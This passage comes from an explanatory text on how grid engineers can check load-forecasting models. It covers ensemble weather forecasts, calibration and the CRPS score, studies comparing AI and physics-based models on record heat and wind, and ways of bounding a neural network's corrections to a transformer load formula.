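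If a guard stops 99% of the network's faults from causing damage, the network can have up to 1.46 faults a year before the formula becomes the better choice. Two years of operation without a fault would be enough to show that the fault rate is within this limit. Engineers need separate evidence for the 99% figure, which must account for faults whose cause also disables the guard.

A simpler model's errors can also be dangerous. For a town that heats in winter and cools in summer, a non-linear model that follows the load curve may be safer than a straight line. A simpler model is safer when its extra errors are small or harmless and nothing else would stop a complex model's faults from doing serious damage.

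### When a range of outputs is better than one

Grid operators need weather forecasts to predict load, wind power and solar power. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow over time, so forecasters run a model many times, usually from slightly different starting conditions. The set of results is called an ensemble, and each result is called a member.

Suppose the utility plans to transfer 5 MW of extra load to its transformer on an overcast day after a load of 80 MW. The town will draw 60 + 1.2T MW at a temperature of T °C, so the total will exceed the transformer's 110 MW limit above 37.5 °C. Half of the ensemble's members forecast 30 °C because a cold front arrives by noon, and the other half forecast 38 °C because it arrives later. The average forecast of 34 °C gives a total of 105.8 MW and no warning, while the full ensemble gives a 50% chance of overload.

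The advantage comes from the probabilities rather than the randomness, since a deterministic formula that calculates a mean and a standard deviation can also provide probabilities.

A tester can't check a probability against a single outcome. If a utility forecasts a 30% chance of overload and no overload follows, the forecast may still have been right. The tester has to group similar forecasts and see whether events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Forecasts that pass this test are calibrated. But in a town with five days above 35 °C a year, a forecaster could give every day a 1.4% chance of being that hot and still be calibrated overall. A useful forecast must also be sharp, meaning that it predicts a narrow range of outcomes.

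The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures both qualities together. For an ensemble of N members x₁ to x_N and an observed value y, *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives it as

CRPS = (1/N) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first part is the members' average distance from the observation, and the second is half the average distance between members, counting every pair. A lower score is better. For a single forecast, the score is the size of the error.

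In the cold-front example, the ensemble members are on average 4 °C from the observation, whether it is 30 or 38 °C. Half the average distance between members is 2 °C, so the ensemble scores 4 − 2 = 2 either way. A single forecast of 34 °C always scores 4, and one of 38 °C scores 0 or 8 with equal probability, which also averages 4. The ensemble has the lowest, and therefore best, score because it represents the real uncertainty.

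Forecasts of rare events are hard to check against records. If a utility correctly forecasts a 2% chance of overload every day for a year, it should see about seven overloads. If the true chance is 4%, it should see about 15, so a year of records gives a fair indication of which figure is right. If the forecast is 0.1%, the utility should expect only one overload in almost three years.

### Weather models and record heat

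The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), ECMWF trained the AI ensemble with a variant of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and starts its members from the physics-based system's initial conditions.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared an AI ensemble with a physics-based one on wind speed at 9,246 weather stations in autumn 2025. The AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse, which may be partly because its grid points were about 30 km apart instead of 9 km. Both ensembles were too narrow, so the observed wind fell outside their range too often. Both did worse than a baseline that used only each station's 50 most recent measurements.

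A simple correction solved much of this. It replaces the ensemble with a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at zero, whose mean and variance are each a constant plus a multiple of the corresponding ensemble value. The researchers fitted the four parameters to the previous 60 days, separately for each station and forecast length. Both corrected ensembles beat the baseline for forecasts up to 11 days ahead, and the difference between them was mostly insignificant beyond day 4. ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so these results describe older versions.

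The researchers also tried a more flexible correction that adds up several fitted curves. The four-parameter version had the better average CRPS for the first week, though the difference was significant only for the first few days. The flexible version was better at forecasting the calmest 5% of conditions, when wind farms produce least.

Studies of record-breaking weather have reached opposite conclusions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that a single high-resolution ECMWF forecast predicted records better than AI models did. Physics World reports that the study's data included 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that AI models behave as if their forecasts were capped at the most extreme values in their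 training data.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Those AI models learned to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, like the 34 °C in the cold-front example. A single physics-based run forecasts one possible outcome, which may be the 38 °C record. If researchers look only at days when a record occurred, that run has an advantage.

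They compared ensembles instead, using temperatures over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if not). Improvements are relative to the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS, all temperatures | Improvement in Brier score, heat records | Records hotter than every member |
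|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | – | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with a simple correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as the AI ensembles, but partly because it predicted too many. Only 72 records occurred for every 100 it predicted, compared with 94 to 97 for the AI ensembles. The uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted too few, and 148 records occurred for every 100 it predicted.

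The result depends on which data set is used as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contains 795,818 record temperatures for 2022. Another ECMWF data set contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles no longer had a consistent advantage when judged against the second set. They again did better than the physics-based ensemble when judged against weather stations, but 50% to 52% of record temperatures were still hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

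*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also finds that AI models do better, on a score of how accurate single forecasts could be. The claim that physics-based models are always better at extremes therefore seems too strong. But the ensemble study covers only one variable in one year, and the wind results favour physics-based models. A utility should test any weather forecast against measurements from its own stations on the days with the worst weather.

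### Between a formula and a network

Engineers can also choose an additive model, like the French load forecaster, which is more flexible than a linear formula but easier to check than an ordinary neural network. For the transformer, such a model could add a learned temperature curve to the existing terms for previous load and solar output. If all the inputs are whole numbers and the tester has confirmed from the code that the model is additive, the tester can work out every output from a baseline run and one run for each other value of each input. That takes 1 + 40 + 60 + 15 = 116 runs instead of 40,016.

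An additive model can't represent interactions between inputs, such as the combined effect of a hot day and high load the day before. The engineers can add a joint term for temperature and previous load, which raises the number of runs to 2,516. A monotonic network can represent some of these interactions, and its highest and lowest forecasts are still at known corners of the input range, but raising any one input must always move the load in the same direction.

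A small decision tree is even easier to check. With three levels of yes-or-no questions, it has at most eight possible outputs, so an engineer can read them all. But its forecasts jump at each threshold, and eight values spread evenly from 18 to 108 MW would be almost 13 MW apart. Standard regression trees and random forests output averages of past loads, so they can never forecast a load higher than any in their training data. This makes their output easy to bound, but it also makes them unsuitable for forecasting a record peak.

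The fourth option keeps the transformer formula and lets a network correct it within a fixed limit:

forecast = 20 + 1.2T + 0.5P − 0.8S + c, where c lies between −5 and +5 MW

The network calculates the correction, and a few lines of ordinary code replace anything below −5 with −5 and anything above +5 with +5. The code should also use zero if the network produces no valid number. Once engineers have verified this code, they can guarantee several things without examining the network:

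- The forecast is always within 5 MW of the formula, so it lies between 13 and 113 MW for valid inputs.
- A hidden spike of 30 MW in the network can add at most 5 MW to the forecast.
- Sensor errors of up to one unit in each input can move the forecast by at most 12.5 MW, made up of 2.5 MW from the formula and 10 MW if the correction swings from one limit to the other.
- If the program uses each forecast as the next day's P, the difference from the formula stays below 10 MW however many days ahead it forecasts. It is at most 5 MW on the first day, 7.5 MW on the second and 8.75 MW on the third, because only half of each day's difference carries over.

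These limits still allow a harmful error. In the example of the substation under repair, the town's true load was 97 MW and the network forecast 86 MW. The limited correction would give a forecast of 92 MW, which appears to leave 18 MW spare. If the utility transferred that much load, the total would reach 115 MW, 5 MW over the limit. The utility would have to increase the safety margin from 8 MW to 13 MW to cover both the formula's errors and the correction.

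The engineers could instead allow only corrections between 0 and +10 MW. The network could then never lower the forecast, so it could not make an underestimate worse. A bad correction would waste at most 10 MW of diesel generation. But if the formula were 20 MW too low on a freezing day, the network could correct only half the error.
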